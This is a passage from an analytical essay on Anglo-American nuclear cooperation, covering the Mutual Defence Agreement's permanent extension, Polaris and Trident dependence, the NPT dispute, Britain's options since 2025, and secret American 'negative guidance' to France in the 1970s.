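| Naval reactors and fuel (Article III) | One submarine plant for Britain, with fuel for ten years | Any number of naval plants, in either direction, with no end date |
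| Material and weapon parts (Article III bis) | Until 31 December 1969 | No end date |
| The agreement as a whole | Until both sides agree to end it | The same, but many duties continue afterwards |

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls the resulting agreement "enduring in its entirety". No part of it has an end date, but either government can still unilaterally stop the exchange of information on a year's notice. That exchange, under Article II, covers most of what Britain needs to know about American weapon designs, so the most valuable part of the agreement is also the easiest to end.

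The lack of an end date also does not guarantee any deliveries. The United States is to transfer material and parts in quantities, at times and on terms that the two sides agree. Before each transfer, the provider must also find that the transfer will not create an unreasonable risk to its own security. Cooperation must follow each country's laws as well, so Congress could stop it with a new statute, much as it did in 1946. Under the amendment, the two governments no longer have to renew their permission every ten years, but the American supply limit remains in place.

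The amendment also requires each government, if the agreement ever ends, to keep protecting what it has received, use it only for the agreed purposes and ask for consent before passing it on. The 1958 text had no such clause, although the two governments may have assumed that secrets would remain secret. The clause is sensible because a provider cannot take knowledge back, but it is still only a legal limit. The provider would have to rely on a former ally to keep its promise, with no further supplies that it could threaten to withhold.

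British politicians objected to losing the regular renewals, which had given Parliament a chance to examine the agreement. Pitt-Rashid at first called many of the changes "housekeeping", but withdrew the word under questioning from the International Agreements Committee and conceded that keeping the renewal date would not be a great disadvantage. The committee later recommended that the government report to Parliament instead, according to the UK Defence Journal.

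### British help for France

Britain had a strong reason to pass nuclear knowledge to France. Macmillan wanted to join the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, and President Charles de Gaulle could block him. Help with nuclear weapons was one of the few things Britain could offer de Gaulle in return. Macmillan raised the idea with Kennedy in the spring of 1961. Kennedy refused, and in January 1963 de Gaulle vetoed the British application.

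After the agreement, Britain could not in practice separate its own knowledge of nuclear weapons from American knowledge, so any serious help to France required American consent. Britain had built and tested a hydrogen bomb before the agreement, and in principle it could still have shared what its scientists knew then, since its papers could be sorted by date. But the scientists had since compared their results with American ones, dropped several lines of work and adopted an American design, so they knew which of their earlier ideas were good. They could have helped France a great deal just by choosing which old British papers to hand over, even if none of them contained American data.

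A later episode suggests how little it might take to get round such a rule. Veterans of the French hydrogen bomb programme, including the physicist Pierre Billaud, have written that William Cook, who had led Britain's work on the bomb, gave France a hint in 1967. They say he let them know, through a French attaché in London, that one of the ideas they were considering was right. France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968. The story depends largely on French recollections, and it is unclear whether anyone in London approved the hint or told Washington. If it is true, Cook provided the positive counterpart of negative guidance by confirming an approach without supplying a design. It would have been hard to show whether his judgement came from the British tests of 1957 or from what the Americans revealed a year later.

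Britain's nuclear cooperation with France avoids much of this problem. Under a 2010 treaty, they share a laboratory at Valduc, in Burgundy, where each can study how its own warheads behave without nuclear explosions. Both countries use the same equipment, but neither has to show the other its designs.

### The submarines for Canada

In June 1987 the Canadian government announced plans to buy ten to twelve nuclear-powered submarines, which could patrol under the Arctic ice for long periods. The main candidates were Britain's Trafalgar class and a French design. Rolls-Royce had built the reactors for the British submarines, but their technology derived from the American plant in *Dreadnought*. Britain therefore needed American consent to sell the submarines, nearly thirty years after the original transfer.

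The wording of Article VII might have left room for argument about a British-built reactor, but Britain did not treat the technology as its own to sell. France had designed its own reactor, so it could offer its submarine without asking Washington. The American help that had saved Britain time in the 1950s now put a British exporter at a disadvantage.

The U.S. Navy opposed the sale because it wanted to protect its reactor secrets and feared that an accident on a Canadian submarine would damage public confidence in its own submarines. Apart from secrecy, the United States had an interest in the Northwest Passage, the sea route through Canada's Arctic islands, where Canadian submarines could have monitored American ones. Canada regarded the passage as its internal waters, while the United States considered it an international strait. A rule meant to protect technology thus gave Washington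 a say over whether an ally could buy equipment that might strengthen its position in a dispute with the United States.

In April 1988 President Ronald Reagan told Canadian Prime Minister Brian Mulroney that he would support the transfer, but Congress could still have objected. Canada cancelled the programme in its April 1989 budget, mainly because of cost. The case is good evidence that the consent rule could apply to technology that Britain had rebuilt and developed for decades, but weaker evidence of how the United States would have used its veto, since the sale ended before a final decision.

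### The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Critics argue that the agreement breaches the Non-Proliferation Treaty, particularly Article VI, which commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. In 2004 two British lawyers, Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin, concluded that it was "strongly arguable" that renewing the agreement would breach the treaty. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2018) uses their opinion to argue that Britain and the United States are improving their arsenals together when they should be working to eliminate them.

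The permanent extension gave this argument new force. Seven members of Parliament asked for a debate in September 2024 because they believed the extension violated both countries' obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The motion, recorded in the UK Parliament's *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), gained 27 signatures. Its supporters objected to an indefinite commitment to collaborate on nuclear weapons.

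The British government's reply, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, is that the agreement does not provide for the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, and is therefore consistent with the treaty. Pitt-Rashid added that the agreement is older than the treaty and that Britain remains committed to negotiating on disarmament. When a member of the Lords committee asked what the government had done about this in the past ten years, he offered to write with details.

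The reply is convincing on Article I, which allows the United States to help Britain as long as it hands over no complete weapon. The agreement's age is a poor defence by itself, because countries cannot usually avoid obligations under a later treaty by citing an earlier one, and the 2024 amendment is more recent than both. But its age suggests that the countries negotiating the treaty knew about the arrangement and chose wording that did not prohibit it.

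The government's case is less complete on Article VI. That article sets no deadline for disarmament and does not expressly forbid a nuclear state from maintaining its weapons in the meantime. Britain and the United States could also negotiate disarmament while the agreement remains in force, and end it if they succeeded. But a state that plans for permanent cooperation on weapons gives others a reason to doubt its good faith. No international court has decided the question. The Marshall Islands brought a case against Britain over its disarmament obligations in 2014, but the International Court of Justice dismissed it on jurisdictional grounds in 2016.

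*What's behind the deepening US-UK nuclear weapon cooperation?*, from the nuclear policy think tank BASIC, makes the broader complaint that the agreement symbolises discrimination within the non-proliferation system. This is harder for the two governments to answer because the discrimination is real, although it is also written into the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

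## British dependence on American missiles under Polaris and Trident

By 1960 Britain knew how to make hydrogen bombs, but the V-bombers, the jets that carried them, were getting old and becoming easier for Soviet missiles to shoot down each year. The government abandoned Blue Streak, its own ballistic missile, and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile that a bomber could launch from outside the reach of Soviet defences. This created a new kind of dependence. Although Britain could keep using the warhead data it already had, it would not get Skybolt if the Americans decided not to build it.

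### Skybolt and the Nassau meeting

By late 1962 Skybolt was behind schedule and over budget, and its first test flights had failed. Kennedy decided not to produce it. The United States had other missiles, but Britain had no other plan for keeping its bombers useful, so a fairly ordinary American budget decision caused a crisis for the British government.

Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau, in the Bahamas, from 18 to 21 December. The *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* records that Kennedy offered to finish developing Skybolt if Britain paid half the remaining cost, and that Macmillan declined because he doubted it would work and could not tell what it would finally cost. Kennedy then suggested Hound Dog, another American missile for bombers, but Macmillan refused it on technical grounds. He asked instead for Polaris, which was already in service on U.S.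 Navy submarines.

Some of Kennedy's officials disliked the idea because they wanted fewer independent nuclear forces in Europe. As a compromise, the two leaders agreed that the United States would supply Polaris missiles without warheads "on a continuing basis", and Britain would build the submarines and the warheads. In return, Britain would assign the force to NATO, aim it according to NATO plans and make it available for a future NATO nuclear fleet. Britain would use the missiles only to defend the Western alliance, unless its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

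This exception leaves very little of the restriction. The British government decides when it applies, and a government seriously considering a nuclear strike would almost certainly believe its supreme interests were at stake. The promise mainly affects peacetime planning.

Time's *Foreign Relations Beyond Skybolt* reported that Macmillan had won a trophy to take home but not the independent deterrent that Skybolt was meant to provide. Polaris had a range of 1,800 miles, nearly twice that planned for Skybolt, but Britain did not yet have a submarine that could fire it. The Royal Navy took over the main nuclear role from the bombers in 1969.

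### The terms of the Polaris Sales Agreement

On 6 April 1963 the two governments signed a detailed contract, which the UK government published as the *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963). It requires the United States to provide missiles, equipment and services in whatever types and quantities Britain needs "from time to time". Officials from both sides agree the delivery dates. This commitment to supply Britain is firmer than the Mutual Defence Agreement's commitment on nuclear material and weapon parts. A British government paper, *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (2024), describes the Sales Agreement as having treaty status and creating continuing obligations under international law. The Sales Agreement sets no end date and no procedure for termination.

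The Americans also supplied blueprints, specifications and manuals. Britain may use them to operate and maintain the missiles, and to make what it needs for repairs and modifications, but the agreement gives it no right to build complete missiles. Britain has wider rights over anything the Americans develop specially for it at British expense, and may have a manufacturer of its choice reproduce those items. The limit on manufacture meant that Britain would have to keep returning to the same supplier, though it might not have built its own Polaris even with full rights, since a factory for a few dozen missiles would have been extremely expensive.

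The price was low. Britain paid the same contract prices as the U.S. Navy, plus 5% towards research and development after 1 January 1963. It paid nothing for the years of development before that date.

A buyer that cannot build a missile may also struggle to judge the quality of the ones it buys. The agreement therefore required the United States to make Britain's missiles to the same designs and quality standards as its own and inspect them in the same way. A British representative could watch the inspections but not overrule them.

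The agreement bars Britain from transferring the missiles, or any related equipment or information, without American consent. Britain also needs American consent to give access to them to anyone other than British officials, citizens and firms working on the programme. Britain must protect secret items about as well as the United States does.

The NATO terms from Nassau became part of the contract, but in a letter of the same date, Rusk (1963) confirmed that the United States would still deliver Polaris if other parts of the Nassau plan failed for reasons beyond either government's control. Britain received the missiles even though NATO never created the multilateral fleet.

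### From Polaris to Trident

A recipient that depends on the provider's production line has to follow the provider's replacement schedule. In the 1970s Britain kept Polaris while the United States moved to newer missiles. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, its own upgrade to help Polaris get past Soviet defences, and later had to pay American companies to make new rocket motors for a missile the U.S. Navy no longer used.

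Britain avoided a repeat with Trident. The two governments amended the agreement in 1980 so that Britain could buy the Trident I missile. When the United States chose to develop the larger Trident II, Britain asked in March 1982 to switch as well, to keep the same missile as its supplier, according to the US Navy's *Polaris Sales Agreement*. HMS *Vanguard* made the first British patrol with Trident II in December 1994. In 2006 the two countries agreed to keep their next submarines and missile systems compatible, which led to a common design for the section of the hull that holds the missiles. Both now use a version of Trident II with a longer service life.

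Each of these decisions was sensible by itself. Using the same equipment as the Americans gives Britain access to a large production line and shared spares, and pursuing Chevaline separately had been expensive. But common equipment makes it harder to change supplier, because a submarine built to carry American missiles may not be able to carry others.

### What Britain could do alone

Britain fully controls some parts of the present system but would struggle to maintain others for long without American help. The times in the table below are rough estimates based on how often each part needs servicing or replacing, because the government does not publish a figure for each part.

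| Part of the system | Who provides or controls it | If American help stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | An American company makes and services them | Britain could fire those it held, but they would become less reliable as services fell due over the next few years |
| Warheads | Britain makes them, with some American parts | Existing warheads would last for years, but new ones would need British substitutes for the American parts |
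| Submarines | Britain builds them, with American navigation and fire control equipment | They could keep sailing until they needed spares that Britain did not have |
| Reactor fuel | Britain relies on the United States | One load lasts for many years, so a shortage would develop slowly |
| Targeting | Britain, which also plans with NATO | Britain could use its existing plans and data, but might struggle to update some of them |
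| Decision to fire | The prime minister | No change |

Lockheed Martin makes the missiles and services them in the United States. British and American submarines draw on a common stock, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND, 2026) notes that the British submarines have to return regularly to the American base at King's Bay, Georgia. Sources disagree about who owns the missiles. CND and UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* describe Britain as leasing them. The Sales Agreement, however, refers throughout to a purchase, as does Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025). The confusion probably arises because Britain paid for missiles but does not keep a separate set. The difference matters little in practice, since Britain could not service the missiles even if it owned them all.

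Britain makes the nuclear warheads, using data exchanged under the 1958 agreement, but it buys the aeroshells, the casings that protect them as they re-enter the atmosphere. The new *Dreadnought* submarines, under construction at Barrow-in-Furness, will also depend on American companies. Lockheed Martin developed their navigation subsystem, and General Dynamics is responsible for fire control on British and American submarines, according to CND.

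Reactor fuel may be the first American supply that Britain tries to replace with domestic production. Centrum.cz's *Deset britských jaderných ponorek pluje na palivo z USA* (2026) reported that the British government was discussing whether to resume making the fuel, but officials had not announced a date, cost or site.

Britain's promise to NATO has left it a good deal of freedom in targeting. The submarines are assigned to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who is always an American, but British commanders can communicate with both NATO and London, according to NTI's *United Kingdom Nuclear Overview*. In 1994 Britain stopped keeping its missiles aimed at particular countries, and SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, found that NATO played no part in the decision. Britain still depends on the United States for some of the software and technical data behind its targeting plans, although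 the extent of this dependence is secret.

The prime minister can order a launch without any American code or permission. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament in November 2024 that this remains true even when the weapons form part of a NATO response (reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons*). He called the deterrent "completely operationally independent". The UK government's *The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent* (2006) had used almost the same words.

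The best-known estimate for the whole system, from a cross-party inquiry called the Trident Commission, is much less reassuring. In 2014 the commission concluded that without any American cooperation the British capability would probably have "a life expectancy measured in months rather than years", as quoted in a news report archived on News Sniffer. The commission recommended replacing the submarines, so the estimate did not come from campaigners against nuclear weapons. Its chairs were two former defence secretaries and a former leader of the Liberal Democrats, as BASIC's *The Trident Commission* shows.

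The estimate is still uncertain. The commissioners had no classified briefings, according to Medact's *Comments on the Trident Commission*, a critical summary by a member of a health campaign group. Chatham House reports that missiles return for maintenance every few years, which suggests some might remain usable for longer than the commission expected. But Britain would also immediately lose technical advice and spare parts, and one missing component can keep a submarine in port. Outsiders would need to know what Britain has in stock to make a better estimate.

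Ministers and the commission could both be right, because independence of operation is different from independence of acquisition. The House of Commons Defence Committee drew this distinction in 2006, in conclusions reprinted by the Acronym Institute. Britain can decide by itself to fire the missiles it has today, but it cannot ensure by itself that it will have working missiles in ten years. France chose both kinds of independence, which the committee considered significantly more expensive.

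### Whether Washington has used its leverage

The United States is not publicly known to have threatened to withhold Polaris or Trident to change British policy, but it has pressured Britain in other ways.

The clearest example of American pressure on Britain is the Suez crisis of 1956, which happened before Britain relied on any American nuclear supplies. Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. Eisenhower opposed the invasion. As investors sold pounds and Britain's reserves fell, his administration refused to support the emergency loan that Britain wanted from the International Monetary Fund. Britain accepted a ceasefire within days, but the United States supported the loan only after Britain also agreed to withdraw.

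Suez showed that Washington would coerce its closest ally over something it considered important. The pressure worked because Britain needed dollars within weeks. Stopping missile maintenance would have weaker effects at first, giving a British government time to negotiate or look for alternatives. It would also be difficult to do quietly and would damage an alliance the United States values. Yet Britain responded to Suez by moving closer to the Americans, and signed the Mutual Defence Agreement less than two years later.

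In the summer of 1973 the United States reportedly stopped sharing some of the intelligence that Britain needed every day. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was angry that Prime Minister Edward Heath wanted to answer an American proposal for a new Atlantic declaration jointly with other European governments. Historians say Kissinger ordered the halt, and some believe he also held up nuclear cooperation. Accounts differ on how much stopped and for how long. Officials in the two countries' intelligence agencies, who relied on each other's work, seem to have been unenthusiastic about the order.

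If these accounts are accurate, the events of 1973 are closer than Suez to the danger that critics of Trident describe, because an American official interrupted secret cooperation to punish Britain in a diplomatic quarrel. But the interruption was brief and did not make Heath give up his European policy. An intelligence service can also easily stop and resume sharing reports, whereas cancelling a missile programme would be much harder to reverse.

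The 1960s provide some evidence on the other side. President Johnson repeatedly asked Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, to send troops to Vietnam while Britain was still waiting for its first Polaris missiles. Wilson refused, and the United States still delivered the missiles.

### Cheap partnership or hidden veto

Supporters of the arrangement argue that Britain gets a modern deterrent for much less than it would cost to develop one. Pollard told Parliament that buying Trident significantly reduced the cost. The United States also gains from British money and scientific work, and from having a second nuclear power in NATO that an enemy must take into account. Lord Coaker, another defence minister, said the agreements were of "considerable mutual benefit", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK government affirms independence of nuclear deterrent*. Kwong (2026) made a similar case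 to American readers in *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship*, arguing that Washington should not underestimate what it gets.

Although both countries benefit from the relationship, Britain could not maintain its missiles without the United States, which could maintain its own without British help. If an American president ended the relationship, the United States would lose some benefits, but Britain could lose its entire deterrent.

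The claim that dependence saves money is also weaker than it used to be. Case (2026), in *Britain's £50bn nuclear reckoning*, reported that nuclear forces will take 20 to 25% of the British defence budget over the coming years, compared with about 13% in France and 8% in the United States. Simon Case, who headed the British civil service until 2024, blamed the high British figure on about three decades in which governments let shipyards, weapons facilities and skills decay. The percentages show that buying American missiles has not protected Britain from most of the other costs of a nuclear force. They do not show that France's missiles are cheaper, since the three countries have defence budgets of different sizes and may count nuclear spending differently.

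Critics see the dependence as a hidden American veto. Dombey, in *Britain's Nuclear Subservience* (2026), objected to politicians calling the deterrent independent when Britain rents its missiles from America. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, cited a report by Plesch, a researcher on nuclear policy, to support the claim that every level of Trident depends on American cooperation. The critics argue that Washington does not need to block a launch, because British ministers know the system depends on American goodwill and will avoid serious quarrels without being threatened.

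This argument is unconvincing as a claim about firing the missiles in an emergency, because a prime minister whose country faced destruction would have little reason to worry about next year's maintenance. It is much stronger for decisions that governments make over years, such as whether to oppose an American war or buy a different missile. It is also hard to test, because if ministers give way in advance, historians will find no threat. Wilson's refusal over Vietnam suggests that any such veto has limits. The Trident Commission conceded, according to Medact's summary, that Britain's independence was "a hostage to American goodwill", but endorsed an expert's view that this was no cause for concern.

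### Doubts about American reliability since 2025

That view depended on continued American goodwill, and many people in Britain became less sure of it after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In March his administration stopped sending Ukraine military aid and intelligence for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. Britain's position was much stronger because, unlike Ukraine, it had an alliance treaty with the United States, but the suspension showed how quickly Washington could cut off a country that depended on its supplies. Later that month Chatham House warned that the United States might ignore its nuclear agreement with Britain, or threaten to do so as leverage.

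Britain has no quick alternative to American missiles. It could develop its own submarine missile, but it would lose the savings that come from large American production runs. A different type of weapon might take even longer. The UK government's *Trident Alternatives Review* (2013) estimated that the warhead for a new cruise missile would take 24 years, according to the Arms Control Association. The existing submarines could not remain in service that long, so Britain would have had to build two new ballistic missile submarines to cover the gap.

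France makes its own submarine missiles, and Chatham House thought buying them could be faster than developing British ones if engineers could make them work in British submarines. Britain would then depend on France, where Marine Le Pen, a leading opposition politician, strongly opposes sharing France's nuclear deterrent.

Britain and France have so far agreed to something more modest. In the UK government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025), issued on 10 July, they stated that their nuclear forces are independent "but can be coordinated", and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response by both. They set up a Nuclear Steering Group under the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office to coordinate policy, capabilities and operations. The group held its first meeting in Paris on 10 December, according to the UK government's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance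 Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration* (2025). According to IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025), Britain had never publicly considered such coordination with any country except the United States.

The declaration mainly concerns the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France might plan patrols together or respond jointly in a crisis, but the published text does not commit France to supplying missiles, parts or maintenance. If American support ended, Britain would have a closer political partner in France but would still run short of working missiles.

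The argument continued in March 2026, when Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, told Parliament that Britain had to choose between leasing new American missiles on the president's terms and building its own. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, replied that Davey did not know what his plan would cost or how it would work. Bowen's *The UK’s return to ‘the sub-strategic nuclear game’* (2026) argued for a second nuclear system, under British control, alongside Trident. A paper by a former head of the Royal Navy, described in Forces News' *NATO faces risk nuclear gap if US support wanes*, urged the government to plan for losing American support, though it did not recommend a complete break. Case agreed that Britain could not end its dependence soon, and thought that a more independent deterrent would cost even more than the present one.

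LBC's *Germany could 'help fund Trident'* (2026) repeated a report, based on an unnamed source, that Berlin was considering financial support for the British deterrent and that German companies might help make or service the submarines and missiles. German money could help pay for the parts that Britain builds itself. But German engineers would need Washington's consent to service the American missiles, because the Sales Agreement bars Britain from giving foreign firms access to them without it.

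## Secret American help to France's nuclear forces

Starting in 1971, American officials secretly helped France improve its nuclear forces, and the public learned of this only in 1989. France builds its own missiles, warheads and submarines, and French leaders have long presented the force as independent. Because the Americans mostly gave advice, they had few parts or services to withhold. They tried to keep control by deciding how much to tell the French and when.

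### The policy of refusal

Kennedy refused to help France partly because of Germany. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) quotes a letter in which Kennedy warned Macmillan that such help would make the Germans significantly more likely to want nuclear weapons eventually. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make them, but a German government might have found that promise hard to defend if Washington had helped both Britain and France.

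Johnson's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (White House, April 1964) covered much more than the Atomic Energy Act did. Johnson ordered officials not to help with French warheads or with the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. They were to stop equipment sales, technology exchanges and contacts between companies that were likely to significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of the French force, and to guard against helping by accident.

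The directive made an exception for countries that put their nuclear forces under NATO plans on the terms Macmillan had accepted at Nassau. De Gaulle had rejected a similar offer of Polaris in January 1963, so the policy excluded France over who would control its weapons.

Officials also had to decide what counted as help. Rusk, in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk*, wrote that they should be equally careful not to deny France things that would not significantly assist its strategic force. By then France had bought twelve American tanker aircraft to refuel its nuclear bombers, which also carried American radio equipment. Pelopidas and Philippe, in *Unfit for purpose*, conclude that the first French nuclear forces lacked technical credibility even with such outside help.

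### Help with existing missiles

In December 1969 the French Armaments Ministry asked the Pentagon for help making its ballistic missiles more reliable, steering them by the stars and improving their re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on the way down. The Pentagon took a month to tell the White House. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, put the contacts on hold. Packard (1970) wrote in *Deputy Secretary of Defense Packard to Kissinger* that the main obstacle was Johnson's directive, which Nixon could reverse without asking Congress.

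Georges Pompidou, de Gaulle's successor, visited Washington in February 1970. He acknowledged that French missiles might not reach their targets but did not quite ask for help. In March, Kissinger told the Pentagon that Nixon had decided to be "forthcoming". John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, went to Paris in June to find out what the French needed. He refused to help with star navigation, which might have made French missiles accurate enough to attack Soviet missile silos.

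After flying home with Foster, Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, wrote to Kissinger asking him not to help France. Smith feared that doing so would damage arms talks with Moscow and relations with Germany. A review by several departments took most of the following year. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's adviser on Europe, complained that the review had not settled whether the aim was to raise France to Britain's level, bring Britain down to France's, or something in between.

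In March 1971 Nixon approved what Kissinger called "minimal aid". The United States would help France improve its existing missiles but not develop new ones. Nixon also chose middle positions on nuclear safety and on the sale of advanced computers, which the French wanted for weapons work.

Under the rules for the missile talks, French engineers sent summaries of their technical problems, the Americans replied with advice, and the two sides then discussed it. The French also showed the Americans a missile factory in Bordeaux. By 1973, according to the State Department's record of a later meeting, Foster believed that the exchanges had dealt with problems such as unreliable navigation equipment, corroding tanks and the risk of an accidental launch.

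The safety talks began in June 1972, after officials had won over the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Americans could explain the principles behind the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, but could not give details of them or share Restricted Data. They also hoped to learn more about the French arsenal. The two governments agreed not to tell third parties about the talks, but the Americans kept the British informed, according to the Wilson Center.

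In July 1972 French officials gave Foster a list of further requests, including smaller warheads and the design of the next generation of missiles. Foster apparently promised more than he should have, and Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, stepped in to prevent any new commitments before that year's presidential election. In March 1973 Nixon allowed a modest expansion that let France get information on protecting missiles from the effects of nuclear explosions, buy small machines that simulated those effects, and receive intelligence on Soviet missile defences.

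### Galley's secret visits and Ford's wider programme

Nixon went further when he met Pompidou in Iceland on 1 June 1973, offering help with the French nuclear programme and saying it carried no "political price", according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. Robert Galley, the French defence minister, then visited Kissinger secretly, at the White House in July and in California in August. If reporters noticed Galley's plane in California, Kissinger planned to say it had been diverted and that Galley was an old acquaintance paying his respects.

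Galley wanted help with lighter warheads, underground testing and missiles that could carry several warheads. An aide warned Kissinger that helping with warhead design and multiple warheads would break a limit the United States had kept to in all its earlier cooperation with France. The aide thought France might even get more help than Britain did if Washington granted every request.

In late September James Schlesinger, the new defence secretary, told Galley that the United States was ready to help with analysing how effective French missiles would be, warning of an attack, underground testing and getting past Soviet defences. It had not yet decided how far to help with multiple warheads or warhead design. Relations then collapsed over the Arab–Israeli war that began on 6 October. Walsh reported in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director* that by March 1974 the Pentagon had not started work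 on any of the new subjects, although the programme Nixon had approved earlier continued.

Pompidou died in April 1974. His successor, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, met President Gerald Ford in Martinique that December, and they agreed to expand the programme. The French sent a long list of requests in January. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* advised Ford to leave out anything that needed congressional approval, including tests of French warheads in Nevada and help with warhead design.

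Ford followed this advice in June 1975. *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* extended American help to the next generation of French missiles. France could get assistance with missiles that released several warheads around one target, but not with the more advanced kind that sent each warhead to a different target. It could also receive basic information about how materials behave in nuclear weapons, but no Restricted Data.

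Ford also prohibited exposing French materials to American nuclear tests in Nevada. A second directive, *National Security Decision Memorandum 299, 'Cooperation with France'* (Wilson Center, 1975), allowed officials to share information on safer underground testing but not to accept French nuclear devices for testing. Kissinger had told Galley in 1973 that France could use American underground test facilities, so the French lost access they thought they had been promised.

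### Why negative guidance seemed to avoid the law

In August 1973, Kissinger explained to Galley how negative guidance would work. Where the Americans could not supply information, he said, "we can critique what you are doing." He compared it to a seminar in which the French would present three possibilities and the Americans would reply that one was wrong and another too complicated.

The Atomic Energy Act regulates the communication of Restricted Data. Kissinger distinguished giving France an American design from judging a French one. Galley repeatedly said that he did not want details of American warheads. He suggested that advice on choosing between two approaches would not need approval from Congress, and Foster and Kissinger agreed.

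Schlesinger was less sure. In September he read part of the Act aloud to Galley and said that the United States could "probably" give negative guidance without a legal problem, but called it "a delicate matter". In *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft (1973) told Kissinger that the Pentagon was worried about going ahead without a formal presidential decision. Nixon would have had to find that France was making a substantial contribution to mutual defence, seven years after it had left NATO's military structure.

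Kissinger's distinction is weak because Restricted Data covers secret information about weapon design in any form. If an American scientist knows from secret tests that an approach fails, and tells a French colleague so, he has passed on the main result of those tests. The distinction is stronger when the American's advice relies only on published physics or general engineering experience. But the French could get such advice elsewhere, and they wanted American advice because of what the Americans had learned from their own weapons.

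Negative guidance also required the recipient to reveal much about its own designs, since nobody could criticise them without seeing them. Galley said France would present all its atomic data to get the advice. Britain had also shared its work with the Americans, but it got designs it could use in return.

### How a few answers can save years

A simple example shows why a little information can be so valuable. Suppose a developer has 16 possible solutions to a problem, only one of which works, and can test each only by building it. If all 16 are equally likely to work, the developer will need an average of (1 + 2 + … + 16) ÷ 16 = 8.5 attempts to find the right one.

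Now suppose an expert who knows the right solution will answer yes-or-no questions. The developer splits the options into two groups of eight and asks whether the right one is in the first group. Each answer halves the options, so after four answers only one is left to build. If each attempt took six months, the work would take six months instead of an average of four years and three months.

The advantage grows with the number of options. For *n* options, trial and error takes an average of (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 attempts, while asking questions takes about log₂ *n* answers. With 1,024 options, a developer would need an average of 512.5 attempts by trial and error, compared with 10 answers.

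The saving also depends on how many solutions each answer rules out. If the developer shows the expert one of the 16 solutions and learns only that it is wrong, 15 remain, and the average number of further attempts falls to 8. An expert who explains why that solution fails may rule out several others as well. A conversation of the kind Kissinger described could therefore save far more than a bare "no".

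Real engineering is less tidy than this, because several solutions may work, and teams can try them at the same time and learn from each failure. France's first priority in 1973 was advice on choosing among three approaches to one part of its warheads. If only one of the three had worked and all were equally likely, trial and error would have taken two attempts on average, so perfect advice would have saved just one. But each attempt might have required years of work and expensive tests in the Pacific. Scowcroft called this advice France's most urgent need and said it would "save them the most time and money".

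American officials made similar estimates for the whole programme. In May 1976, Rumsfeld wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford* that timely help could save France up to three to five years, although France could eventually develop the technology itself. Rumsfeld wanted a more cautious policy, so he had some reason to emphasise how much the help would benefit France.

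The Pentagon's rules were poorly suited to this kind of help. They generally limited the exchanges to information that was unclassified or Confidential, the lowest level of classification. Officials can check a document's classification before releasing it, but a spoken answer has no marking, and its value depends on what the listener already knows.

### Rationed help as leverage

Kissinger had political aims for the programme beyond strengthening the French force. He feared that the European Community would unite against American interests, and he hoped that nuclear help would keep France close to Washington and make it a rival of Britain. According to Burr, Kissinger wanted to make Galley "drool". He wanted the French to think they might get ahead of the British, but he intended only to keep the two even.

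In private talks, Foster called France's nuclear programme the worst in the world and thought the Americans could speed it up. Kissinger wanted France to be "over the hump" by 1976, but he also wanted to control every step.

In his memorandum to Henry A. Kissinger, "Nuclear Cooperation with France", Helmut Sonnenfeldt (1973) explained how American advice could make France dependent on the United States. If France planned its new missiles around that advice, it would need more as the work went on, and Washington could control how much it gave and how quickly. France would need less advice as its engineers learned, whereas Britain's dependence on American missile servicing has no obvious end.

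Kissinger used this leverage after the war of October 1973, when he was furious at European governments for opposing American policy in the Middle East. An American general warned Galley that French policies were removing the political basis for military cooperation. The French understandably thought the Americans had gone back on their word, because Nixon had promised that his offer came with no political conditions. France still refused to join the common energy policy that Washington proposed to oil-importing countries in February 1974. The Pentagon then made plans to freeze or slow even the help it was already giving.

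The pressure seems to have made Pompidou resentful. Michel Jobert, his foreign minister, later said that Pompidou felt the Americans had misled him about how far they would cooperate, and that this seriously affected his attitude in his last year. Jobert was one of Washington's sharpest critics, so he may have exaggerated.

American officials tried the same approach with Giscard. In *Briefing Memorandum From the Counselor (Sonnenfeldt)*, Sonnenfeldt and Lord advised Kissinger in December 1974 to avoid any general commitment and provide the help gradually, so that Giscard would "think twice about the costs of opposing us." In February 1975, Kissinger told Schlesinger that they had to "dribble this out."

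The results under Giscard were mixed. In December 1974 France offered $100 million to settle an American claim over the bases it had closed in the 1960s. Laird had suggested asking for a settlement of financial claims in return for more missile help, but the timing alone does not prove a connection. In March 1976 Kissinger wrote to the French foreign minister about France's plan to sell Pakistan a plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The minister replied that he saw no reason not to sign the contract, according to the Office of the Historian. France did not back out until 1978.

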